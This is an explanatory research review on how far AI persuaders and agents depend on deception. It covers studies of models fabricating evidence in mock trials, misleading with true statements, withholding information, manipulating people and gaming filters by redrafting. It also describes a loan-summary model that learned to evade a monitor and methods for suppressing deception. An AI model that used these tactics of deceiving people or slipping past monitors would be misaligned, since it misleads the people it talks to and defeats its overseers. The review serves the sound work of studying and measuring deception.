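The accuracy of a conversation's claims also poorly predicts how much it persuades. In Study 2, the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims for the theory raised belief by 11.5 points, almost as much as the average conversation. In Study 3, the most accurate quarter raised belief by only 5.1 points, so the Study 2 result doesn't establish that false claims added nothing. Some theories have more true facts in their favour than others, and many of the accurate conversations in Study 2 were probably about those theories. The instruction may also have changed more than accuracy, for instance by leading the model to mention facts on both sides.

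How much deception helps a persuader also depends on how long the false belief lasts. After each conversation in which the model had argued for a theory, participants learned that it might have misled them, and a second AI conversation corrected its false claims. In Study 2, this lowered belief by 15.4 points, to 3.2 points below its level before the first conversation. A persuader whose false claims are exposed this thoroughly does worse than one who never spoke. An evaluator who measures belief only right after the first conversation would miss this effect.

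### Models that lie and models that refuse

In Study 4, Costello and colleagues tested four of the most capable models at the time. The prompt allowed all of them to invent evidence, so any restriction came from the models' training.

| Model | Argued for the theory when told to | False claims | Belief change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
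| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.4% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

Among the three models that usually followed instructions, the one that made the fewest false claims raised belief the most. The models differ in many other ways, as they did on Vending-Bench, so this doesn't mean that false claims weakened Grok's or Gemini's arguments.

GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in 62.5% of the conversations where the prompt told it to argue in favour, and openly refused in another 15.6%. Its result of −14.0 therefore mostly reflects its willingness to mislead people, and is very weak evidence of how persuasive it would be if it argued for a theory using only true statements. If an evaluator compared a lying version of a model with an honest version that behaved like GPT-5.2, nearly all of the measured "reliance on deception" would come from the honest version's refusal to do the task. Evaluators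 should therefore report how often the model attempted the task and how well it did when it tried, as well as the overall average.

Study 4 also asked participants to write a mock social media post about the theory before and after the conversation and say how likely they would be to share it. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23 points, but the share of participants who would publicly post in favour of the theory rose by only about 9 percentage points, which could be due to chance. When the models argued against the theories, that share fell by 24 percentage points and the share who would post against them rose by 22. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they post than about what they privately believe. A campaign that relied on people's posts to spread a theory would have gained much less from these conversations than the belief ratings suggest.

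### Training a model to persuade jurors

Instructions mostly do not change a model's habits. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) instead trained models to persuade, first with no penalty for misconduct and then with one.

The experiment uses 1,221 criminal trials held at the Old Bailey in London between 1674 and 1913. One language model plays the prosecutor and receives a fixed list of evidence. Another plays a juror, who can't see the list. After each of three rounds, the juror reports the probability that the defendant is guilty. The fixed list makes fabrication much easier to detect than in an open conversation, because an auditor, also a language model, can check whether each factual claim appears on it. On a sample of 30 trials, human reviewers agreed with 95% of the auditor's verdicts about which forms of misconduct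 had occurred.

The researchers trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, for 100 steps with a reward that depended almost entirely on how far the juror's belief moved. The figures below are for a stubborn juror, who initially assigns a 10% probability to guilt.

| Prosecutor | Belief shift before training | Belief shift after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.37 | 0.86 |

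The largest possible shift is 0.9, so the trained models almost always convinced the juror. They also made more than six fabricated claims per trial, up from about one before training, although the prompt told them to be honest about what they presented. In one trial, Qwen3-4B cited made-up surveillance video from a pub. The trained models fabricated more in two tasks they had not been trained on, selling a house and giving nutrition advice.

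The juror had little reason to doubt these claims, because the evaluator had told it that the prosecutor might reveal only part of the evidence but that whatever it revealed was true, even though the prosecutor could still lie. The juror was like the trusting buyer in the earlier market example, except that the buyer had no such assurance. A juror told that the prosecutor could invent evidence would probably have discounted what it was shown, and the training would then have rewarded fabrication less.

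### What a penalty removed

Wei and colleagues first tried to prevent misconduct with a prompt that defined 31 acceptable strategies and 11 forbidden ones, including false information, misrepresentation, threats and telling the juror what to believe. Before training, the prompt reduced the number of forbidden strategies per trial by 6% for Qwen3-4B and 14% for Qwen3-8B. Training the models on clean example conversations reduced it further. But once they were rewarded only for moving the juror's belief, the models soon returned to the forbidden strategies. They sometimes used these strategies even when their written reasoning identified them as forbidden.

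The researchers then subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each forbidden strategy that appeared in a trial, and trained the models for 200 steps. All the runs in the next table used the guidance prompt. Some also began with clean examples written by a stronger model, GPT-5.4-mini.

| Prosecutor and starting point | Forbidden strategies per trial | Belief shift |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, guidance only | −56.7% | +27.3% |
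| Qwen3-8B, guidance only | −55.3% | +26.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, guidance and clean examples | −72.1% | +31.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, guidance and clean examples | −60.5% | +48.5% |

In every run, the model became more persuasive while using far fewer forbidden strategies. Evidently, the untrained models had not made the best use of the acceptable strategies. Frozen-policy removal, which would only delete the fabrications from their speeches, would not have revealed this room for improvement.

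These gains are nearly two-thirds smaller than the earlier result for Qwen3-4B, whose belief shift grew by 76% when it trained without a penalty, but the penalty may not account for all of the difference. The earlier run also used a prompt without the guidance, began with a different level of persuasiveness and lasted half as long. To measure the penalty's effect, an evaluator should compare two runs that start from the same model and prompt, train for the same number of steps and differ only in the reward.

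Even that comparison would not measure reliance on deception. The penalty covers threats and other pressure as well as falsehoods, and it reduced pressure more than it reduced distortion of the facts. The remaining misconduct therefore contains a larger share of deception than before. The penalty's design may be partly responsible. It is a flat 0.3 for any use of false information in a speech, so a model that has already invented one piece of evidence can invent five more without further penalty. A model also still gains from fabrication whenever it moves the juror by more than 0.3. Penalizing each fabricated claim would fix the first problem but not the second.

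### Which strategies went with success

Wei and colleagues also looked for the strategies that accompanied large changes in belief. They collected 8,800 trials with different prompts, some of which told the models to use only one strategy. Because some cases have stronger evidence and some prompts produce better prosecutors, they subtracted the average effect of each case, and of each combination of prompt and model, from both the juror's final belief and the record of which strategies were used. They then correlated the remaining differences in belief with the remaining differences in strategy use.

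Misrepresentation, false information and telling the juror what to believe were among the strategies most strongly correlated with larger shifts, and among those whose use grew most during training without a penalty. Some acceptable strategies, such as logical appeals and giving the juror a first figure to compare against, were also associated with larger shifts.

The adjustment handles the problem of difficulty discussed in the previous section, but it can't separate the effects of strategies that tend to appear together. For example, a speech that invents a witness may also be more confident and better organised. The results also don't show how much less successful a prosecutor would be without false information, because it could switch to another strategy, such as a logical appeal.

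*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reduces the first problem by comparing prompts instead of conversations. The researchers randomly assigned prompts to participants, then related the average number of claims each prompt produced to the average attitude of the people who received it. Because the assignment was random, differences between prompts can't be explained by the participants or their topics. The same design could compare prompts that produce different numbers of false claims. But a prompt that leads a model to make more false claims may also change its tone, so the evaluator would still need prompts that are otherwise as similar as possible.

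### Fabrications the model believed

To find out whether the prosecutors knew that their fabrications were false, Wei and colleagues collected 100 fabricated claims from each model at the start, middle and end of training without a penalty. They asked the models whether each claim about the case was true. In one version of the test, the model saw only the case and the evidence. In the other, a judge interrupted the trial to ask the question.

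The models wrongly accepted some of the fabrications as true, so part of what the auditor counted was error instead of deception. Training seems to have made the models worse at noticing fabrications, since later versions of a model made more mistakes than earlier ones on the same claims. It also seems to have made the fabrications more blatant, since the claims that the models invented later in training were easier to recognise as false.

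The models also made more mistakes when they were asked the question during the trial. Wei and colleagues take this as a sign that pressure makes a model less able to recognise its own fabrications. But a prosecutor questioned in front of a juror has an obvious reason to insist that its evidence is true, so some of those answers may have been further lies. The answers given outside the trial are therefore better evidence of honest error.

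The researchers added training in recognising fabrications, which should have reduced fabrication if ignorance were the main cause. The models became almost perfect at identifying fabricated claims but used forbidden strategies about as often as before. Penalised training greatly reduced forbidden strategies without making the models much better at recognising fabrications.

A rule that blocks every claim missing from the evidence list would remove the model's mistakes along with its lies. To block only the lies, the evaluator could ask the model about each claim outside the trial and block those it labels false, but the juror would then still hear the mistakes.

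### Permission to invent statistics or manipulate

Other experiments give a model permission or encouragement to mislead, then compare it with a model that has neither. In *Tailored Truths*, Timm, Talele and Haimes (2025) had 33 people debate GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on topics such as space tourism and internet access. Each participant completed every version of the debate once, with a different topic each time, and rated their agreement on a seven-point scale before and after each debate.

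In the statistics version, the prompt told the model to use realistic-looking figures and allowed it to invent them if no real ones were available. In the personalised version, the model knew the participant's age, job, personality and other details. The mixed version used three copies of the model. One suggested how to appeal to the participant, another supplied statistics, which could be invented, and the third wrote the reply.

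| Version of the debate | Average shift towards the model's side | Participants who moved towards it |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.78 | 42.7% |
| Statistics | 0.82 | 43.5% |
| Personalised | 0.48 | 34.0% |
| Mixed | 1.15 | 51.0% |

Permission to invent statistics added only 0.04 points on its own. Timm and colleagues noticed that the invented figures often missed what the participant cared about. In one debate, the model tried to win over a supporter of climate regulation by citing the costs to corporations. The mixed version might have succeeded because it chose statistics that suited the listener. If so, fabrication would help only when combined with personal information.

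The data are too limited to show whether false statistics made the model more persuasive. The mixed version beat the simple one by 0.36 points, but each average has a margin of error of more than 0.45. The mixed version also let the model plan its reply in private, which could have helped even without false statistics. Nothing in the simple prompt prevented the model from making up facts. A better test would keep the three-part arrangement and the personal information in both conditions, and allow only genuine statistics in one of them.

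*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) reports a much larger experiment on a broader kind of misconduct. It tested Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. The model tried to influence their views on public policy, their choice between two investment funds or their preference between two health supplements. One group talked to a model that had a hidden goal and was told to use manipulative techniques. A second group talked to a model that had the same kind of hidden goal but was told not to invent misinformation or deceive the participant. A third group read one-sided information cards instead of talking to the model.

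In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative technique when the prompt asked for manipulation, compared with 8.8% when it did not, but the two versions had similar effects on people's policy views and on their willingness to sign a petition or donate money. In the other domains, the manipulative version did better on some measures. It more often strengthened people's existing preference for an investment fund and more often reversed their preference between supplements.

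These results suggest that Gemini 3 Pro gained little from extra manipulation when discussing policy, but they don't show how well it would have done without any. The more restrained version still used some manipulative techniques and hid its goal from participants, which is a form of omission. Many of the techniques the researchers counted as manipulative, such as appeals to fear and guilt, don't require deception. Participants were less likely to move towards the model's position when it used these appeals, although their initial resistance may have prompted the appeals.

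### Changing the goal instead of the moves

Some experiments that compare "truthful" and "deceptive" persuasion measure something other than how much a persuader's success depends on deception. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), people took a quiz with two possible answers to each question while a persuader tried to influence them. The persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or wrong answer to each question. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers.

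People who took the quiz alone were right 70.2% of the time. People were right 82.4% of the time when Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, argued for the correct answer, and 55.1% of the time when it argued for the wrong one. The model therefore got people to choose the wrong answer it argued for in 44.9% of cases.

The gap between 82.4% and 44.9% overstates the advantage of truthful persuasion, because most people already knew the right answer. Compared with people who took the quiz alone, Claude raised the share of right answers by 12.2 percentage points when it argued for them and lowered it by 15.1 when it argued against them, so by this measure it was slightly better at misleading people. But it also had more room to mislead them. Truthful persuasion could raise the share of right answers by at most 29.8 points, and Claude achieved 41% of that. Deceptive persuasion could lower it by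 up to 70.2 points, and Claude achieved 22% of that.

These comparisons show how easily people can be led to true and false conclusions, but not how much Claude relied on deception, because Liu and colleagues changed Claude's goal without changing whether it could make false statements. Banning false statements might barely reduce a persuader's success in arguing for the right answer, since the facts support it. But a persuader who knows the right answer can't honestly try to convince someone of the wrong one.

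The answer depends on what people know beforehand. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran similar tests with questions about science, logic and probability. When participants were unsure of their first answer, GPT-4.5 changed their minds 76% of the time when it argued for the truth and 82% when it argued for a falsehood, a difference that chance could easily explain. When participants were confident, GPT-5 succeeded 78% of the time with the truth and 63% with a falsehood, though chance could explain this gap too. Human persuaders succeeded 65% of the time with the truth and 33% with a falsehood, a much wider gap.

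Jones and colleagues also varied how reliable the adviser had been in four earlier conversations. In one experiment, the adviser then tried to talk participants out of a correct answer they were confident about. Among participants who had learned the right answer after each earlier conversation, an adviser that had always been truthful succeeded 67% of the time, and one that had always argued for falsehoods succeeded 21% of the time. Among those who never learned the right answers, the truthful adviser succeeded 38% of the time and the untruthful one 48%, a difference that could be due to chance. A record of honesty made a later falsehood more effective, but only when people learned that the earlier advice had been true. An evaluator who tests a persuader in a single conversation would miss both this benefit of honesty and the possibility that a persuader can build trust honestly and then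 use it to deceive.

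## Why deceptive moves cannot be fully removed from free language

When an agent chooses its moves from a fixed menu, an evaluator can label every deceptive move and delete it. A language model writing freely has too many possible messages for this. It builds each message from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With 50,000 tokens to choose from at each step, it can write 50,000¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴⁷⁰, different messages of 100 tokens. Most are gibberish, but even if only a tiny share were readable, there would be too many to list.

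Even a complete list wouldn't help, because the same sentence can be honest in one conversation and deceptive in another. "The engine has never given trouble" is true of some vans and false of others, and it is an honest mistake if the seller never heard about the repair. "It passed its inspection last month" misleads a customer who assumes inspectors check the engine, but not a mechanic who knows they don't. Whether a message is deceptive depends on its content, the speaker's beliefs and what the listener is likely to conclude from it.

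A mask for free language therefore has to classify each message in context. It will miss some deceptive messages (leakage) and block some honest ones (over-removal).

### Misleading truths get through

Fact-checking is the easiest way to judge a message, but it would have missed most of the deception in a recent experiment. In *Intentional Deception as Controllable Capability in LLM Agents*, Starace and Soule (2026) built a character for a text-based role-playing game that steers other AI players into acting against their own beliefs and motives. The system infers what kind of player it is facing, then writes a reply to mislead that player. Of its successful deceptions, 88.5% used misdirection, meaning true statements with misleading framing.

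*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) gives a higher share of misdirection, 95.8%, when discussing the same research. The reason for the difference is unclear. The lower figure is safer to use because it appears in both the original paper's abstract and a later dissertation, *Which Truths to Tell* (Starace, 2026). The dissertation describes 2,880 games and puts fabrication at 10.5% of successful deceptions. The character's interference lowered the share of games in which its targets performed well from 71.6% to 57.8%.

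On either figure, a fact-checker would fail to block about nine in ten of the successful deceptions. Blocking the fabrications might not even eliminate the remaining tenth, since the character could switch to misdirection.

These shares describe one system in one game, and other models favor different tactics. *Triadic Werewolf* (2026) had models play a version of the party game Werewolf and, in one of the roles, report the tactic behind each statement they made. DeepSeek reported using fabrication in 55 of 88 statements in one condition, and Llama reported using misdirection in 63 of 110 in another. A fact-checker would have restricted DeepSeek much more than Llama, so an evaluator might have wrongly concluded that DeepSeek depended more on deception.

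Agents also mislead with true statements when nobody designed them to deceive. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) simulates a company in which AI agents divide two tasks among four employees. Alice and Carol have each told a colleague in confidence that they won't work with Bob because of past harassment, but one of them has to. Their agents can read these messages and have instructions to keep private matters private. Another agent keeps asking Alice's and Carol's agents why they want the task without Bob. They can decline to answer, which the paper counts as honest.

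Of 140 agents run by seven open-weight models, 135 tried to avoid Bob.

| What the agent did | Agents |
|---|---|
| Made at least one false claim | 41 |
| Made no false claim, but gave a true consideration in place of the real reason | 66 |
| Deceived nobody, mostly by declining to explain | 28 |

Masking false claims would not have affected 66 of the 107 deceptive agents, and the other 41 could have deceived in the same way as those 66. Even when agents made false claims, they usually started from something true, such as Alice's real past projects, and drew a conclusion that contradicted other information they had read.

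An agent can also make its excuse true. In another test, a colleague asked whether Alice was free at 4 pm, and Bob then proposed 4 pm, his only free slot, for the first meeting on his task. When Alice wanted to avoid Bob, her agent, GPT-5.6 Sol, used the colleague's request as a fixed commitment that kept her from working with him in 8 of 10 runs. When she didn't, the agent usually asked the colleague to meet at another time. Accepting a meeting is an ordinary calendar action, and once the agent accepts, Alice is in fact busy at 4 pm. A mask that checked the action and the statement separately would flag neither.

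### Omission leaves nothing to block

An agent can deceive by withholding information, and may send no message at all. In *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues simulated GPT-5.4 agents that gathered resources and could write freely to each other or stay silent. Depending on the agents' goals, 61% to 93% of rounds with premeditated deception contained no deceptive message, because the agents planned to withhold information rather than state anything false.

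An evaluator must decide what an agent should have said before forcing it to disclose what it left out. No seller tells a customer everything about a van, and what counts as relevant depends on the customer. This also makes omission hard to test for. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 50 benchmarks and found that all of them test fabrication, nine test omission and only three touch on misleading truths. An evaluator checking a mask will therefore find many tests for fabrication, which the mask is most likely to catch, but few for omission or misleading truths.

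Forced disclosure can also reduce an agent's success by more than its lies had increased it. In *Four Bridges*, Casey, Simeone and colleagues (2026) had four agents choose among four rooms. Three contain food, which gives 2 points to an agent that is alone, 1 point each to two agents, and nothing to three or more. The fourth is a "death room" where agents lose a point, and only one agent knows which room that is. The researchers classify this informed agent as deceptive if it neither shares what it knows nor uses it to help the others, so silence can count as deception.

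In one set of games, the informed agent was Qwen3.6-27B. The researchers compared the ordinary model with a version they steered towards honesty, as in the Among Us experiment, and a version trained to be honest. Each version played 49 games.

| Informed agent | Deceptive | Alone in a food room |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 86% | 80% |
| Strongest steering | 0% | 27% |
| Honesty training | 6% | 37% |

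The steered agent lost 53 percentage points, but it had repeatedly warned the others as well as stopped deceiving them. If everyone heeds the warning, four agents have to share three food rooms, so at most two can be alone, and the average agent is alone at most half the time. An agent that stays silent while someone else walks into the death room avoids this crowding. Casey and colleagues also note that the other agents responded faster than the informed one, so they could act on its warning before it had secured a room.

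If silence counted as honest, the measured reliance on deception might be much lower. The researchers didn't run a version in which the agent could stay silent but not mislead anyone in words, so it is unclear from the games how much of the 53 points comes from active deception and how much from withholding information.

### Honest messages that look deceptive

A judge strict enough to catch true but misleading statements will also block much honest communication. An honest van seller can open with the low mileage, sound enthusiastic and leave the worn floor mats until later. Misdirection also works through emphasis, so a mask that suppresses emphasis will weaken honest persuasion.

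Removing deceptive moves can also remove tact. A negotiator who calls a poor first offer "a helpful starting point" may be telling a white lie, and blunter wording could end the talks. According to *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025), white lies and malicious lies correspond to different directions in a model's internal activity, and researchers can steer them separately. An evaluator might therefore be able to leave white lies in place. An evaluator who removes them should say so, because the measured loss will include the effect of blunter wording.

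Confidentiality can conflict directly with honesty. With no instruction about confidentiality, 71% of the agents in the staffing experiment revealed that Alice or Carol wanted to avoid Bob. A moderate instruction reduced this to 29%, and a strong one to 1%. The share of agents that deceived nobody also fell, from 38% without an instruction to about 20% with either one. A mask that blocked every evasive answer would push the agents back towards revealing the secret. Their results would then reflect the effect of breaking a confidence, or of abandoning what their employee wanted, as well as the effect of being honest.

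Fiction contains false statements that deceive nobody. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes a test prompt that casts a model as a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro told the President that all was well, but it also narrated its character's posture and facial expression, so it may have treated the prompt as a request for a story. An evaluator who blocks such replies will make a model worse at writing fiction without learning anything about its honesty.

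### A range from two restrictions

In the original van example, the seller's reliance on deception is 30 percentage points. A mask that blocks the lie but misses the misleading truth lowers the seller's sales rate only from 80% to 74%, so its reliance appears to be 6 points. A stricter mask that blocks every sales pitch and lets the seller only hand over the van's full records would lower the rate to 35%, so its reliance would appear to be 45 points.

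Neither figure is right, but together they put limits on the answer. A loose restriction blocks only moves that are clearly deceptive, and so leaves every honest move available. A strict restriction allows only moves that are clearly honest. The agent can't do worse under the loose restriction than under a perfect mask, and it can't do better under the strict one. Therefore:

**V(A) − V(loose) ≤ reliance on deception ≤ V(A) − V(strict)**

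For the van seller, reliance lies between 6 and 45 points, so deception helped, but the evaluator can't tell exactly how much. The evaluator can narrow the range by adding safe moves to the strict version. For example, adding approved honest pitches that sold the van 47% of the time would lower the upper limit to 33 points. If someone recognised the statement about the inspection as misleading, blocking it would raise the lower limit.

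The limits hold only if the loose mask blocks no honest moves and the strict mask blocks every deceptive one. The lower limit can be too high if the loose mask blocks a good honest pitch, and the upper limit can be too low if the strict mask misses a deceptive move. The agent must also search equally well under both masks, and its listeners must not treat it differently because of them.

How much an imperfect mask distorts the result depends on the best moves it misclassifies, not on how many. If a mask blocks 99% of the ways to word the misleading truth, the seller can still reach 74% with a wording that remains. Wrongly blocking honest pitches barely lowers the seller's success if an equally good one remains, as it usually will in free language. For an agent that searches well, leakage is therefore likely to distort the result more than over-removal, and reliance will tend to look too low.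 For an agent that gives up when the mask blocks its first message, reliance will tend to look too high.

### Why filters weaken when agents keep trying

Letting an agent rewrite its blocked messages also gives it more chances to get a deceptive one past the filter. If a filter stops 90% of deceptive drafts, and each draft has an independent chance of getting through, then:

**chance that at least one of n drafts gets through = 1 − 0.9ⁿ**

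For ten drafts, this is 65%. The table shows what happens if the van seller keeps redrafting its lie and makes the honest pitch only after every draft has failed. It assumes the filter always blocks the misleading truth and always allows the honest pitch.

| Drafts of the lie | Chance that one gets through | Measured reliance (true value: 30) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 27 |
| 3 | 27% | 22 |
| 10 | 65% | 10 |
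| 22 | 90% | 3 |

A better filter delays the problem. If a filter stops 99% of deceptive drafts, the chance that at least one of ten gets through is about 10%, but after 105 drafts the chance is back to 65%. A training run can easily include that many.

Honest messages need far fewer attempts to pass the filter than deceptive ones. If the filter wrongly blocks 9% of honest drafts, as the MACHIAVELLI deception classifier appears to do, an agent with three attempts will get an honest message through 99.9% of the time. A limit of two or three drafts would therefore prevent most over-removal without giving a deceptive agent many chances.

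Real drafts aren't independent. Ten rewordings of the same false price may all fail for the same reason, and the formula then overstates the leakage. But an agent that learns from its rejections can get more deception through than the formula predicts, and training rewards whatever gets through. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that learned to summarise loan applications under a reward that favoured applicants of certain nationalities. A monitor penalised explicit mentions of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, which influenced the decision without triggering the monitor.

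An evaluator who trains an agent against a filter therefore can't use the same filter to show that the deception has stopped. People, or a judge not used in the training, should check a sample of the messages the filter let through. The evaluator can then report how much deception the filter missed along with the result.

### Working out what a model believes

The mask also requires information about the agent's beliefs to distinguish a lie from an honest mistake. Those beliefs seem easy to infer when a van seller has a repair record in its files, but this is harder when the prompt itself may change the model's beliefs.

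Smith and colleagues told Gemini in a prompt that it was Qwen, a model from another company. Gemini kept to this identity under ordinary questioning and gave it up only when shown convincing evidence or given prompts close to a jailbreak. When the researchers used prompts from an honesty benchmark instead, Gemini almost always identified itself as Gemini again once it was told it could stop role-playing. An evaluator who had established in a separate conversation that the model knows it is Gemini would label both sets of answers as lies. Smith and colleagues think the first prompt changed the model's belief, which would make "I am Qwen" an honest mistake.

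Asking the model directly works only if it answers honestly, and a model that is maintaining a lie may not. The earlier courtroom experiment partly avoided this problem by asking the prosecutors about their claims outside the trial, but the Gemini example shows that a model's beliefs may differ between the two settings.

A model's written reasoning can help identify deceptive claims, but it may contradict itself. Of the 41 agents that made false claims in the staffing experiment, 20 acknowledged beforehand that the claim was false. Eighteen of these then argued the doubt away, and 12 ended up treating the claim as true. A mask would block those 12 claims if it relied on the agent's first thought, but allow them if it relied on the last.

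Instructions can also make such evidence scarcer. Taraz and colleagues took a version of the prompt with strong confidentiality rules and added an instruction never to lie for Alice. The rates of false claims and misdirection hardly changed, but the number of agents that made a false claim without acknowledging it rose from 9 to 16 in 100. They call this effect small and suggest that the instruction led agents to skip the doubt instead of becoming honest.

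An evaluator can test intent more reliably by changing what the listener knows. Suppose the van seller learns that the customer has already read the repair record. If it stops claiming that the engine has never given trouble, it was probably making the claim to influence the customer's belief. If it repeats the claim, it may be following a habit or misunderstanding the record. The evaluator would have to run this test for many messages, and a model might still drop a sincere claim because it noticed that the customer disagreed.

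### Changing the conversation instead of filtering it

An evaluator can avoid some of these problems by limiting how agents communicate. In *When Agents Lie* (2026), agents playing six simple games wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then chose an action. An evaluator can automatically compare the announcement with the action, much as the Diplomacy researchers could check whether a move broke a contract. The private plan also gives evidence of intent. In the conditions with the most deception, more than 90% of the announcements that agents broke were ones they had already planned to break.

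The drawback of a restricted message format is that the agents no longer negotiate in ordinary language. They can't explain themselves, make an unusual offer or mislead by emphasis, so the result may not apply to agents that can. The evaluator should use the same format with and without the deceptive moves. Otherwise, the measured difference will include whatever the agent loses by no longer writing freely. Agents can also interpret the same message differently, even in a restricted format. The models in these games disagreed about whether an announcement was binding, and some exploited others throughout ten rounds.

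A fixed list of evidence, like the one in the courtroom experiment, exposes invented facts but doesn't prevent misleading selection. A prosecutor can still present three items that suggest guilt and omit a fourth that gives an innocent explanation for them. A fixed list also rules out honest research, so an agent that would have found better evidence will look more dependent on fabrication than it is.

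Required disclosure deals with selection, but only for facts that someone thought to list. For example, the van seller could be required to state every repair in its first message. As in the room game, the measured loss would then include what the agent loses by giving up information that an honest agent might have been entitled to keep. To separate this effect from the effect of removing deception, the evaluator could add a version in which the agent must disclose the same facts but can still deceive in other ways.

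An honest rewriter would be a second model that receives the agent's draft, removes anything misleading and sends the rest. This avoids most blocked messages and failed attempts. But the rewriter needs all of the agent's relevant information, and its own writing affects the result. A good rewriter might improve the seller's honest pitch, making the seller look less reliant on deception than it is, while a clumsy one would weaken the pitch and make the seller look more reliant. Rewriting all messages in both conditions, but correcting deception in only one, would remove some of this bias.

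Wording can have a large effect even when both agents being compared are honest. In the room game, the steered model wrote longer warnings, and 4% of the other agents expressed doubt about them. The honesty-trained model wrote one-line warnings, and 37% expressed doubt. At least one agent entered the death room in 22% of the honesty-trained model's games and in none of the steered model's.

The evaluator can give the listener the truth instead of restricting the speaker. A customer who has the repair record won't be misled about the engine by the lie or the misleading truth, however the seller words them, or by a meaningful silence, so nobody has to classify messages. The evaluator should tell the seller that the customer has the record, because a seller that doesn't know will waste its pitch on a lie that can't work and may lose the customer's trust.

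This method measures how well the agent does against an informed listener, which matches how well it would do honestly only if an honest agent would have revealed the same facts. The van seller's honest pitch mentions the repair anyway, so the two results should be close. In Among Us, telling the crewmates who the impostors are would end the game almost immediately, even though an impostor who just kept quiet might count as honest. The method also fails when no one knows the truth, or when the deception is about the agent's own intentions.

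Casey and colleagues tried a milder version, in which they told all the agents that one of them knew which room was the death room, but not which agent it was. Deception fell sharply in six of the eight models tested as the informed agent. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, went from deceiving in 90% of games to none. But outright falsehoods became more common. Informed agents made a false statement about a room or their own knowledge in 42 of 392 games, up from one, nearly always by denying that they knew anything. The change left every move available, so it shows how agents respond to better-informed listeners rather than how much they relied on deception.

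### Suppressing deception inside the model

An evaluator might be able to remove deception without judging each message by changing the model's internal activity. One method uses a sparse autoencoder, which breaks this activity down into many "features". Another model usually labels the features, with names such as "deception and betrayal". The evaluator can then turn down the features whose labels mention deception and let the agent write freely.

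*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) found that adjusting features related to deception did not stop a model from lying in a hidden-role game. Each model received a made-up transcript in which it secretly leads one team and the other players demand to know its side. All 38 models lied at least once, although the number of trials per model ranged from 2 to 30. The researchers then adjusted more than 100 of these features in Llama 3.3 70B. With the features at their minimum, the model still claimed to be on the other team, even though the same tool could stop it from mentioning bananas.

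In a second model, most features labeled as related to deception stayed inactive while the model lied. The labels may have been wrong, or lying may depend on many features at once. DeLeeuw and colleagues call their findings preliminary.

Other researchers have had more success.

- *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) adjusted deception-related features in the same Llama model, including one for "tactical deception" that DeLeeuw and colleagues had also tried. The model's truthfulness score on a benchmark averaged 0.44 with the features turned down and 0.20 with them turned up.
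- *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) identified features by hand in a small Qwen model. Turning down the ten most common ones eliminated deceptive answers to all the prompts that had produced them. Turning them up also made half of those answers non-deceptive, which suggests that the features don't simply control how deceptive the model is.
- Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, steered Llama-3.1-70B away from omission and fabrication separately. On a scale from 0 to 100, its average omission score fell from 49.7 to between 14 and 17. Luikham left out misleading truths because it was hard to get the model to produce them spontaneously.

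Luikham's controls show why the evaluator needs a comparison with random changes. Steering the model against fabrication made 86% to 97% of fabricated answers honest, but steering it in random directions also made 35% of them honest. Some of the improvement may therefore come from disturbing the model in any direction, which could also make it a worse negotiator.

How researchers find the steering direction seems to matter. The successful steering in the room game used a direction that didn't rely on automatic labels. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* found this direction by comparing a model's activity during honest and dishonest answers. In the examples, the model had made a mistake at work and a person affected by it asked what had happened. An honest answer had to disclose the mistake, so the direction also pushes the model to volunteer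 information. This may explain why the steered agent in the room game gave so many warnings, and makes it more likely that the steered impostors in Among Us lost partly by confessing.

This kind of steering is therefore at the strict end of the range. It could give an upper limit on how much the agent relies on deception if a separate check found no remaining deception and the model played as well as before in tasks where deception doesn't help. A filter on false statements could give the lower limit for the same agent, but none of these studies used both methods.
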